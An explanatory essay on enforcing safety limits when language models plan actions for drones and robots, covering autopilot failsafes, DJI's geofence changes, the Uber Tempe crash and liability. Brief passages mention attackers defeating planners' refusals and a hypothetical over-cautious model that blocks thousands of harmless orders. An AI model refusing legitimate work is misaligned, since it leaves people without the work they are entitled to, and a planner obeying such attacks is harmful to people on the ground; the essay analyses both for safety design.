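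John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this effect in ordinary software, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. A version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. An integrator can measure the effect for a planner and a reviewing model only by testing the two together.

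A very simple guard allows a better argument. Littlewood and Rushby developed it after one of them helped assess Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could claim it was fault-free. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that the claim might be credible.

The chance that both layers fail on the same order is at most the rate at which the complex layer (the model) fails, multiplied by the probability that the simple layer (the guard) has any fault. This calculation assumes that a faulty guard fails every time the model does. If the model misses 1 in 80 harmful orders and an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the guard has a fault, at most 1 in 8,000 harmful orders get past both. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the guard's code contains a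 fault does not depend on which order arrives.

The result still needs the term C for shared causes of failure, including a misunderstanding of what the rule should be. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C when a system's channels have almost nothing in common. A value that low could not be justified for a robot whose guard uses the planner's world model. The argument also does not cover a guard that relies on a neural network to detect people, because nobody can credibly claim that such a network never fails.

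### After an update

Refusal tests on one version of the planner do not bound the failure rate of the next version, because it is a different program. Suppose the old version refused all of 3,000 harmful orders, which supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. If the integrator tests the new version on only 100 of those orders and it refuses them all, the bound is 3 per cent. Supporting the 0.1 per cent bound again takes 3,000 trials of the new version. These take less than two hours with text alone, at two seconds each, but three weeks of continuous work on a physical robot, at ten minutes each.

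A provider's record of harmless updates is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five harmless updates, that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of unlimited severity, so even an update that fixes a known bad refusal needs a full retest.

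*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes making updates part of the test. The benchmark changes the version of one of a robot's capabilities, then measures how often the robot's tasks still run validly and how often someone has to restore the old version. It also tests whether rules that worked in one setting still hold on another robot, at another site, or outside the simulator.

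Evidence that a guard is reliable applies only while the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini write that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to predict it for one environment from tests in another. A heavier camera on a drone, or a steel roof near its satellite receiver, can therefore invalidate the evidence even if nobody has changed the guard's code.

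Updating the planner can also change how often the guard fails. The rate of 1 in 1,000 came from the old planner's commands, and a new planner may send the drone more often to places where people are hard to detect. A proof that covers every possible call remains valid after the update.

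## Drones as a test case

Civilian drones had limits on where they could fly long before anyone connected language models to them, so there is a record of how people use those limits and why they remove them. Most of the limits run in the autopilot or in the app that controls it. A planner sends its commands to the same autopilot, and the autopilot's settings determine what happens when a flight goes wrong.

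### Fallback actions in open-source autopilots

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots that let operators choose in advance what a drone does after a fault. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the choices in order of increasing severity: warning, hold (hover), return, land, disarm (stop the motors) and flight termination, which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute.

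| Event | Fallback actions available in PX4 |
|---|---|
| The drone crosses the geofence | Warn, hold, return, land or terminate |
| The pilot's radio link fails | Hold, return, land, disarm or terminate |
| The link to the ground station fails | Hold, return, land, disarm or terminate |
| The battery runs low | Warn; land; or return first, then land or terminate at a lower charge |

The operator can also choose no action for the first three events. If two events happen together, PX4 takes the more severe action. By default, it usually hovers for a few seconds before acting, so a person can take over from the radio control or the ground station. A planner connected in place of the ground station could also take over, so its tool should block flight mode changes during a fallback action.

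ArduPilot offers similar choices. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a multi-rotor drone that loses its pilot's signal can fly home, but it lands if it has no usable satellite position. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests returning at one threshold and landing at a lower one. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* explains that the drone then stays in its new mode until the pilot changes it, so the action is latched.

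These settings respond only to a broken link, so they won't trigger if the model stops replying while its server keeps the connection open. The integrator needs a separate timer that starts a fallback action when no valid command arrives.

The battery check can also fail without a warning from PX4. PX4 can estimate the time needed to fly home and turn the drone back when the battery has only that much flight time left. If PX4 measures the battery itself, it can estimate the remaining flight time only if the operator has entered the battery's capacity. Without that estimate, the check never triggers, although the simpler limits on percentage charge still work.

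PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner boundary where the drone can stop before it reaches the outer one. PX4 recommends a gap at least as wide as the braking distance, plus an allowance for wind and position errors, but the software does not check whether the operator has left enough room.

A planner that sends one `fly_to` after another also gets less protection than a person who uploads a whole route. PX4 checks every leg of an uploaded mission against the geofence, but it checks only the destination of a single go-to command. The integrator therefore has to make the tool check the path to each destination.

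### A way home through a forbidden zone

Suppose an electrical substation stands between the boiler house and the landing pad at the inspection drone's site, and the integrator draws a no-entry zone around it. The battery runs low while the drone is beside the boiler house, and the autopilot starts a return. The straight line home crosses the substation. If the drone flies that line, PX4's rule of taking the more severe action gives these results.

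| Action set for the geofence | Result when the drone enters the zone |
|---|---|
| Warn or hold | It flies on, because return is more severe |
| Return | It flies on, because it is already returning |
| Land | It lands at the substation |
| Terminate | Its motors stop and it falls on the substation |

None of these settings keeps the drone out. Termination also requires the operator to change a second setting, which PX4 leaves off by default because termination is dangerous. *Plane Flyaway recovery*, a user's post on PX4's forum, describes a related failure. His plane was already in return mode, flying in the wrong direction, when it crossed a fence whose action was also "return". The fence had no effect, and he recovered the plane only by switching modes. His account fits the rule, though it is only one user's reading of his own flight log.

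The remedy is to plan a route around the zone. The development version of PX4 described in *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* continually recalculates the shortest way home that stays within the fences. If it finds none, the drone flies straight home and the breach action still applies, even if that action is termination. The software may find no route because the landing point is inside a forbidden zone or the fences have too many corners for it to process. Safety margins can also close a gap between two zones, and the operator gets no error message about the closed gap until a return begins.

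A detour takes longer than the straight route, so PX4 uses the planned route to estimate how much battery the drone needs to get home, and the drone turns back earlier. If the straight route takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 100, a drone that turns back with 90 seconds of battery can reach the pad only through the forbidden zone.

ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Dijkstra’s* describes a similar planner for multi-rotor drones and ground rovers, which the operator has to select. Other products leave the conflict unresolved. WISPR Systems, a drone maker, tells customers that its aircraft takes the shortest path home even if that path goes outside the fence. At the inspection site, the integrator could add a second landing place beside the boiler house, which would shorten the flight and avoid the substation.

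A fence also stops working when the drone loses track of its position. ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* says that a multi-rotor drone flying autonomously with a fence then lands, because the software can no longer tell how far outside the fence the drone might go. Landing limits how far the drone can stray, but may bring it down on the substation.

### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

In PX4 and ArduPilot, the operator draws the fences and can delete them. DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, drew fences for its customers through a system called GEO, which it says it introduced in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that a DJI drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user when it was near one and would not enter it. DJI was then working with AirMap, a mapping company, to add temporary restrictions, such as those around stadiums during events. Blocked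 places included airports, power plants and the White House, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, and the system could also recognise temporary restrictions around wildfires.

A user with a reason to fly in a blocked zone applied to DJI and received an unlocking licence after someone reviewed the application. Esri, which makes mapping software, explained in *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* that zones that only produced a warning needed no unlock.

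DJI began to replace the blocks with warnings in the European Union in 2024. DJI (2025) announced the same change for most of its drones in the United States from 13 January 2025. Its US apps now show zones from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and alert the pilot without stopping the drone. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) described the change as placing full responsibility on operators.

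DJI gave several reasons in a follow-up post. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not required geofencing. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. DJI's old map did not always match the FAA's. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI's unlock, a delay that was most serious for emergency services.

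Such a wait is a false block, and DJI's complaint about it is strong. Two of DJI's other claims are weaker. The company says the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", although the drones had refused to enter restricted airspace. It also says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gives no figures.

Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* objected that the change made it easier to fly illegally over military bases and airports. The EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* presented the change as an act of the Chinese government. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the US change months earlier but postponed it to make sure the update worked.

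The critics are right that a warning does not stop someone who means to break the law, but a block may not stop a determined owner either, because he has physical access to the drone. *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force's investigators (AFOSI), reports that a man who flew a drone over a space base in California had exchanged messages about software hacks for drone altitude limits. A court sentenced him to four months in jail. Blocks are more useful against carelessness, which is probably far more common.

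DJI could have kept the blocks and made its drones unlock automatically when the FAA approved a flight, which would have removed the wait near airports. But emergency services that fly under other permissions would have needed their own way to unlock, and DJI would have had to keep its maps current.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a small drone hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that drops water on fires, over Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the aircraft's left wing. Two crew members were on board.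 The FAA had banned drone flights near the fires.

Repairs cost at least $65,169. The collision also briefly stopped all aerial firefighting at the Palisades Fire, according to FLYING's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty*. Akemann received 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and had to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025).

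The collision happened before DJI switched to warnings, so the switch cannot have caused it. The Justice Department's account does not mention a geofence or name the drone's maker, but Newsshooter and The EurAsian Times both call it a DJI drone. If they are right, the drone crashed while DJI's apps still enforced no-fly zones in the United States, and those zones did not keep it out.

A geofence could have stopped this flight if it had contained the FAA's ban. The ban was only days old, so a map stored on the drone before the fires would not have included it. The drone or its app would have needed an update before takeoff or during the flight.

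A new zone sent to drones already in the air may not take effect on all of them. According to PX4's *Geofence*, the autopilot rejects any new fence that a flying drone would immediately breach. A drone already over the fire would therefore reject the new fence, and someone would have to order the drone out separately.

A distance limit doesn't require a current map. The FAA generally requires pilots to keep their drones in sight. A cap of 500 metres from the launch point would have stopped Akemann's drone after a fifth of its flight. But it would also stop delivery drones permitted to fly further, and it would not protect a low-flying aircraft within the 500 metres.

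Geofences do not detect other aircraft. PX4 has a separate function that responds to the positions some aircraft transmit, but it does nothing about an aircraft that transmits no position. The drone also has to receive a transmitted position early, because in ten seconds an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second covers 600 metres, while a drone descending at 3 metres a second drops only 30 metres.

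A warning would have prevented the collision only if Akemann had been unaware of the ban and had been willing to obey it.

### Language models as drone pilots

Suppose Akemann had told a language model to "show me the fire damage". The request is not hostile, and the model could not have known about a ban that was only days old unless the host supplied that information.

An early benchmark, *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (2024), tests models that write code to control drones. It classifies threats as harm to people, objects or infrastructure, or as breaches of FAA rules. Its four sets of test orders cover deliberate attacks, unintentional attacks, rule violations and useful tasks. The benchmark categorises the model's response to each order, and two AI judges assess any code in the response.

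The useful tasks show when a model scores well only because it refuses. Suppose two hypothetical models each receive 10,000 orders, 10 of them harmful.

| Model | Harmful orders refused | Harmless orders refused | Harmful orders missed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 40% | 0.5 | 3,996 |
| Permissive | 80% | 5% | 2 | about 500 |

The cautious model stops 1.5 more harmful orders but wrongly blocks about 3,500 more legitimate ones. An integrator could reduce this trade-off by enforcing airspace rules with a geofence. The model would then not have to refuse requests merely because they mention an airport, and could be strict about orders with a harmful purpose.

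A judge that only reads code cannot tell whether the drone will overshoot a fence, because that depends on how the aircraft brakes.

The 2026 simulations of DroneServer and of Liu and colleagues' drone and rover also included the software around the model, and the results of both support using code to enforce boundaries. They provide little evidence on whether a model can recognise a harmful purpose, the task for which an integrator would most need the model.

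### Spoken orders to drone swarms

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. The six-month contest had five phases, and the later ones included finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Much of the public information about the bidders comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

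According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, did not enter a bid, but two of its partners included its open-source model in theirs. The spokesperson said OpenAI would ensure that any use followed its usage policies. Two unnamed people said the model would only translate voice commands and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets.

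The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, Claude's developer, proposed using the model to translate orders and coordinate the drones, but not to make decisions about targets or weapons. People would have been able to monitor the system and shut it down. Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon instead chose SpaceX and xAI, which were reportedly working on the whole project, and two defence companies that had partnered with OpenAI.

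The Pentagon wants to use AI agents across the battlefield and has pushed for commercial models on classified networks without the usual restrictions on their use. But several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands, not control how the drones behave. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) criticised the plans for a lack of oversight.

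These positions place the limit on weapons in different parts of the system. OpenAI's usage policies can forbid a use, as a contract does, but they cannot stop a command from reaching a drone. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can at least withdraw access. It has much less control over an open-source model, which customers can run on their own computers.

A limit in the model would mean that the model refuses to pass on an unlawful or mistaken attack order. It would have to judge the order from a few spoken words and whatever data it received, and a wrong refusal could leave soldiers without support. Anyone who has a copy of an open-source model can also retrain it to refuse less.

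Limits in the deployment are easier to check than model refusal. If the translating model has no tool call for weapons, it cannot release a weapon through its tools, no matter what it misunderstands. An interlock can also require a person to authorise each weapon release through a separate channel.

The boundary between translation and control is less clear than the companies' descriptions suggest. A document from one bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. A model that turns "hold the eastern group" into commands for particular drones is a planner, and if it picks the wrong group, the software below it will carry out the mistake. Some drones attack by flying into their target, so an ordinary movement command can deliver the weapon. Leaving out a "fire" command does not prevent such an attack unless arming the warhead needs separate permission.

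### Physical limits and permissions

| Limit | What it depends on | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before a fence, or keeping enough battery to get home | Speed, position and charge | Autopilot settings that the planner cannot change |
| Keeping clear of aircraft | The positions of both aircraft | Automatic avoidance, with restricted airspace as a second protection |
| Staying out of airports and fire zones | Current law and individual approvals | A block linked to official data, with an authorised way to unlock it |
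| Using a weapon | Lawful authority and a judgement about the target | An interlock under human control, backed by a contract |

The battery limit needs no exception for privileged users, because a drone can't fly on an empty battery no matter who authorizes it. Permission to enter a fire zone depends on who is flying, such as a sightseer or a fire crew, and it can change during a flight. A guard can therefore enforce that permission exactly only to the extent that its records are current.

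DJI's warnings leave the decision to a human pilot who reads them and is responsible for the flight. If a language model sends the commands, the warning may appear only in an app that nobody is watching. Even if the host passes the warning on, the model receives it as more text. An integrator who puts a model in charge of such a drone therefore has to restore the block in the tool.

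## Who could have prevented the harm

Suppose the integrator does not restore that block, and the drone hits a firefighting aircraft. The planner issued the command, but punishing a program achieves nothing, so in practice we need to ask who could have stopped the flight. In the article that the Oxford Martin School republished, Barez asks whether the blame for an injury belongs to the user who gave the order, the company that built the robot's body or the company that trained the model. He omits the integrator, who usually controls more of the limits than any of those three.

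### What each party controls

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on security and privacy, divides a robot that runs on a large model into seven components. They include perception, planning, the motors, the software that passes messages between the parts, and outside services such as cloud servers. A fault in one component can cause harm through another, for example when a compromised cloud service sends the planner false information.

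Different firms often supply these components, and each firm can limit only what it controls. In the table, the operator is the business that runs the machine day to day, and the user is whoever gives it an order.

| Party | Limits it can set | What it can test | What it can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refusals learned in training | The model's replies, usually without the customer's machine | The model, if it runs on the provider's servers |
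| Machine maker | Caps on force and speed, emergency stop, autopilot functions | Braking, sensors and fallback actions | The machine's built-in software |
| Integrator | Tools, guard, system prompt, choice of model and sensors | The whole product | Nearly all of these, through updates |
| Operator | Site map, staffing, training, permission to unlock | The machine at its own site | Settings that the integrator left open |
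| User | The order itself, and whether to press stop | Very little | The order |
| Attacker | None | The other parties' limits, by trying to defeat them | Whatever the others left unprotected |

One firm can have several roles. A hospital that builds a delivery robot from a rented model and a purchased chassis is both integrator and operator.

### The argument from control

1. Responsibility for a harm falls on whoever could have foreseen it and prevented it at reasonable cost.
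2. Integrators and makers can foresee that a planner will sometimes issue a bad command.
3. They can set a measurable limit, such as a maximum height, cheaply in the tool or the controller.
4. If such a limit is missing and someone gets hurt as a result, the fault is therefore mainly theirs, even though the model gave the command.

One way to define "reasonable cost" is to compare the price of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a height check takes $2,000 of an engineer's time and lowers the chance of a $2 million collision from 3 per cent to 1 per cent over the life of a fleet. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000, so leaving it out is hard to excuse. If a second position sensor on every drone would cost $50,000 in total and lower the chance by another half a percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of only $10,000, and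 the comparison would not require it. But the integrator saves the $50,000 while people on the ground bear the risk, and those people could fairly ask the integrator to spend more than the comparison requires.

Under this argument, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. An attacker who tricks a planner into flying a drone at a crowd is fully responsible. The integrator is still responsible for leaving out a distance limit, because published tests had shown that attackers can defeat a planner's refusals most of the time.

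The case is harder when the provider replaces the model without documenting the change and keeps the same name. Suppose the old model never commanded a flight above 30 metres, and the new one commands a flight at 60. The integrator could not have predicted that particular command, but it could have predicted that a rented planner would eventually issue a bad one. A height check would have stopped this command, so the argument still holds for height.

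Sometimes only the model applies a limit, such as refusing to film people through windows. The old model may have refused every such request in the integrator's tests, while the new one complies. If the provider switches models without notice, only the provider knows that the tests are out of date. It could easily have told the integrator, so it is mainly at fault, unless it offered a version of the model that does not change and the integrator chose not to use it.

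A user who disabled the guard had the last chance to prevent the harm, but the integrator's share of the responsibility depends on how easy the guard was to disable. If the user opened the case and rewired the motor drive, the integrator could hardly have stopped him. If the app has an off switch and the guard blocks 20 harmless flights a day, the integrator should expect people to use the switch, as the F-16's developers expected pilots to do. The integrator could have reduced the false blocks or let only a supervisor use the switch.

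The third premise fails when nobody could have written the rule, as with the kettle and the child's hand. The integrator is not at fault for omitting an impossible rule, but it chose to put the robot in a kitchen with children, and it could have capped the amount of water in each pour. If it had set every useful cap and carefully tested the model's judgement, and a child was still burned, perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong. The integrator might still owe the family compensation, since compensation does not have to depend on fault.

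### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had no language model, but complex software controlled it, Uber had switched off a simpler safeguard, and a person was responsible for catching the software's mistakes. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

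The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, the system did not use its record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it trained its backup drivers to watch for them.

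With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. It held off braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. Its limits also allowed braking of at most 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. If a crash was unavoidable within these limits, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

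The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the one-second delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres a second. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 metres a second,

or about 18 miles per hour. This ignores the time that brakes take to build up.

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo had made it possible for Uber to switch the emergency braking off.

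| Safeguard | Who controlled it | State that night | Evidence that it could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | Off | Avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulated versions |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Uber | Held back for a second, then limited to a gradual slowdown | Uber's later software avoided the crash in simulation |
| A second employee in the car | Uber | Removed about five months earlier | No direct test |
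| Review of video of the drivers | Uber | Rare | Reviews had caught 18 other drivers breaking the phone rule |
| The backup driver | The driver, Rafaela Vasquez | Looking down | An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond |

Volvo ran its own simulation and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. In the three versions that still ended in a collision, the car was travelling at less than 10 miles per hour on impact. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by driving the same model at a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

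By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command took priority. These changes show that Uber could solve the technical conflict between the two braking systems. It had also ended the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, and the same settings might have caused trouble at 45.

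The argument from control therefore puts most of the responsibility on Uber, which controlled four of the five safeguards and had foreseen the danger and trained its drivers for it. Volvo has a smaller share, because it could have refused to let Uber switch off the braking until the two systems could work together.

Prosecutors, however, charged the backup driver, Vasquez, and not Uber. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. The article also says that Uber quickly settled with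 Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

### Moral crumple zones

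A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water's level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

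Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, for which Vasquez was later charged. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only if she had little control over the outcome and took blame that belonged to others.

The evidence on control is mixed. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had accurate information in front of her, because nothing blocked her view of Herzberg and the street was lit. She could take over by touching the brake or the steering wheel. But she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it.

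The NTSB found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The software gave her no signal when it began to hold back the brakes, and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact. According to a human-factors review on the website Visual Expert, the agency contradicted itself by describing this weakness in detail and then naming her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

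The two findings can both be right. If most people would eventually stop paying attention in that seat, Vasquez deserves less blame for doing so, and Uber deserves more for relying on her. But letting attention drift is different from repeatedly looking at a phone, if that is what she did. The term therefore fits her only in part. She had enough control to bear some of the blame, but prosecutors charged only her, even though the agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes. The agency does not assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a moral verdict.

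Integrators can create the same situation by asking a person to approve a planner's tool calls. If an operator's employee reviews 400 calls a shift and one call in 10,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous call about once in 25 shifts, after thousands of harmless ones. The integrator can test whether her approval protects anyone by adding test calls that she should reject and that cannot reach the machine. If she approves 6 out of 20, the approval step misses roughly 30 per cent of dangerous calls, and the integrator should not rely on it or blame her alone when it fails.

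### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it. If the machine changes its behaviour through learning, neither can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be fairly blamed. The machine cannot be responsible either. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*.

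Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own target and commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmer may have warned of that risk, and the officer who sent the weapon did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

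Matthias infers a lack of control from unpredictable behaviour, but this inference fails for measurable limits. Nobody can predict every call that a language model will make, but a guard can reject any height of 40 metres or more without predicting the calls. An integrator who leaves out the guard gives up control they could have had.

The gap is more plausible for harms that only judgement could prevent. A common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the outcome. Someone who releases a dog with an unknown temper in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they could not predict which one. The same reasoning applies to a firm that puts an untested planner in a nursery. It is less convincing when the firm has tested the planner well, warned its customers and set sensible caps, because taking a small risk with care is often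 reasonable.

Others reply that people should prevent the gap by keeping *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The machine must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The machine's actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

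A human in the driver's seat does not guarantee either condition. Uber's system did not account for a relevant fact, the direction in which Herzberg was walking. The design decisions trace back to people who were not in the car. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations also had those duties. A requirement for human control can therefore help create a moral crumple zone if a company meets it merely by adding someone to watch.

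### Rules and logs as evidence

A deterministic guard can make it easier to assign responsibility because anyone can read its rule, and the integrator can have it log every decision. A useful log would include the tool call, the measured state, the decision, the versions of the rule and the model, and who last changed a setting. After an accident with the inspection drone, an investigator could use the log to decide whom to question first.

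| Entry in the log | First party to question |
|---|---|
| A call for 60 metres passed because no height rule existed | Integrator |
| The guard blocked the call, but the aircraft flew anyway | Maker, or whoever left another route to the motors |
| The guard measured 14 metres to the nearest person, who was really 3 metres away | Integrator, for its choice of sensors |
| Someone at the site widened the fence that morning | Operator |
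| The model's version differs from the one that the integrator tested | Provider, if it gave no notice |

When a rule is in a system prompt, an investigator can still read it, but a log of the model's output does not establish why the model failed to follow it.

The Tempe investigation shows the value and the limits of such records. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the drive. Before the drive, the camera facing her had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked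 at Uber's own messaging app on a work phone. If the lawyers are right, Uber's working practices had more to do with the crash than the NTSB's finding suggests.

Uber's records were also incomplete. The company kept notes of a video check only when the check found a violation, so it could not document how often it had checked. An integrator should log the commands that its guard allows as well as those it blocks, and keep a copy where none of the parties can edit it, because otherwise the firm with the most to lose may hold the only evidence.

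Logs can also draw attention to the last event before the harm, which is often something a person did or failed to do. Gong and colleagues classify research on robot security by the part of the system where a risk begins, even if the consequences appear elsewhere. Investigators could also look for where the risk began. In Tempe, the last log entry is a late turn of the steering wheel, but the decision to switch off Volvo's braking came much earlier.

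### Shifting the burden to the integrator

A model provider could use the argument from control to avoid responsibility altogether. After almost any accident, the provider can name a guard that would have prevented it and say that the integrator should have added it. Google DeepMind already tells testers of its robot models that safe use is their responsibility.

Part of this view is well founded. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot predict every way others will use their models, and that tests before release may miss abilities that appear only when a customer adds tools or hardware. Once a model controls a robot, its mistakes can cause physical harm, and several firms in the supply chain must coordinate to manage that risk. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing that responsibility. Still, the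 paper says that safeguards in the model remain important and that the other measures should complement them.

But the argument from control also applies to providers. Only the provider can retrain a rented model, and it may be the only party able to detect a fault that is rare for each customer. If 50 integrators each record one strange command in a year, each may treat it as an accident, while the provider could find the same error 50 times. A provider that promotes a model for robots can foresee physical harm much more easily than one whose customer breaks its terms by connecting a general chatbot to a forklift. For harms that only judgement could prevent, the integrator has no cheap alternative to the model, so it needs the provider to share the model's failure rates and announce changes in advance.

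The parties can settle much of this before an accident by writing down who sets each limit, who tests it and whom they must tell before changing it. For the inspection drone, the integrator would be responsible for the height rule and the operator for the site map, and the provider would have to announce a new model early enough for the integrator to repeat its tests. A small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large provider. Barez expects commercial pressure to keep favouring fast deployment over careful engineering until regulators assign liability explicitly.

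## What the law says when a limit fails

European Union safety rules set out what a manufacturer must build into a machine before selling it, and liability rules determine who pays if the machine injures someone. New liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 and new safety rules on 20 January 2027. In the United States, liability comes mostly from state law, and juries often decide after an accident whether a machine should have had a guard.

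### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. It replaces a directive from 1985.

Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the machine, in the cloud or as a subscription service. A rented planner therefore counts as a product, and its provider as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. But an integrator who builds exempt software, such as a free autopilot, into a robot and sells the robot is liable for the software's defects and cannot pass that liability to the volunteers who wrote it.

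A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions. One of the Directive's examples is a voice assistant that controls other products, which is similar to a planner on a provider's server. The integrator is liable for a defective component that it built in or authorised, and so is the component's maker. An injured person can claim the whole sum from either firm, and the firm that pays can try to recover a share from the other. A small software company can agree with the integrator in advance that the integrator will not seek a share from it.

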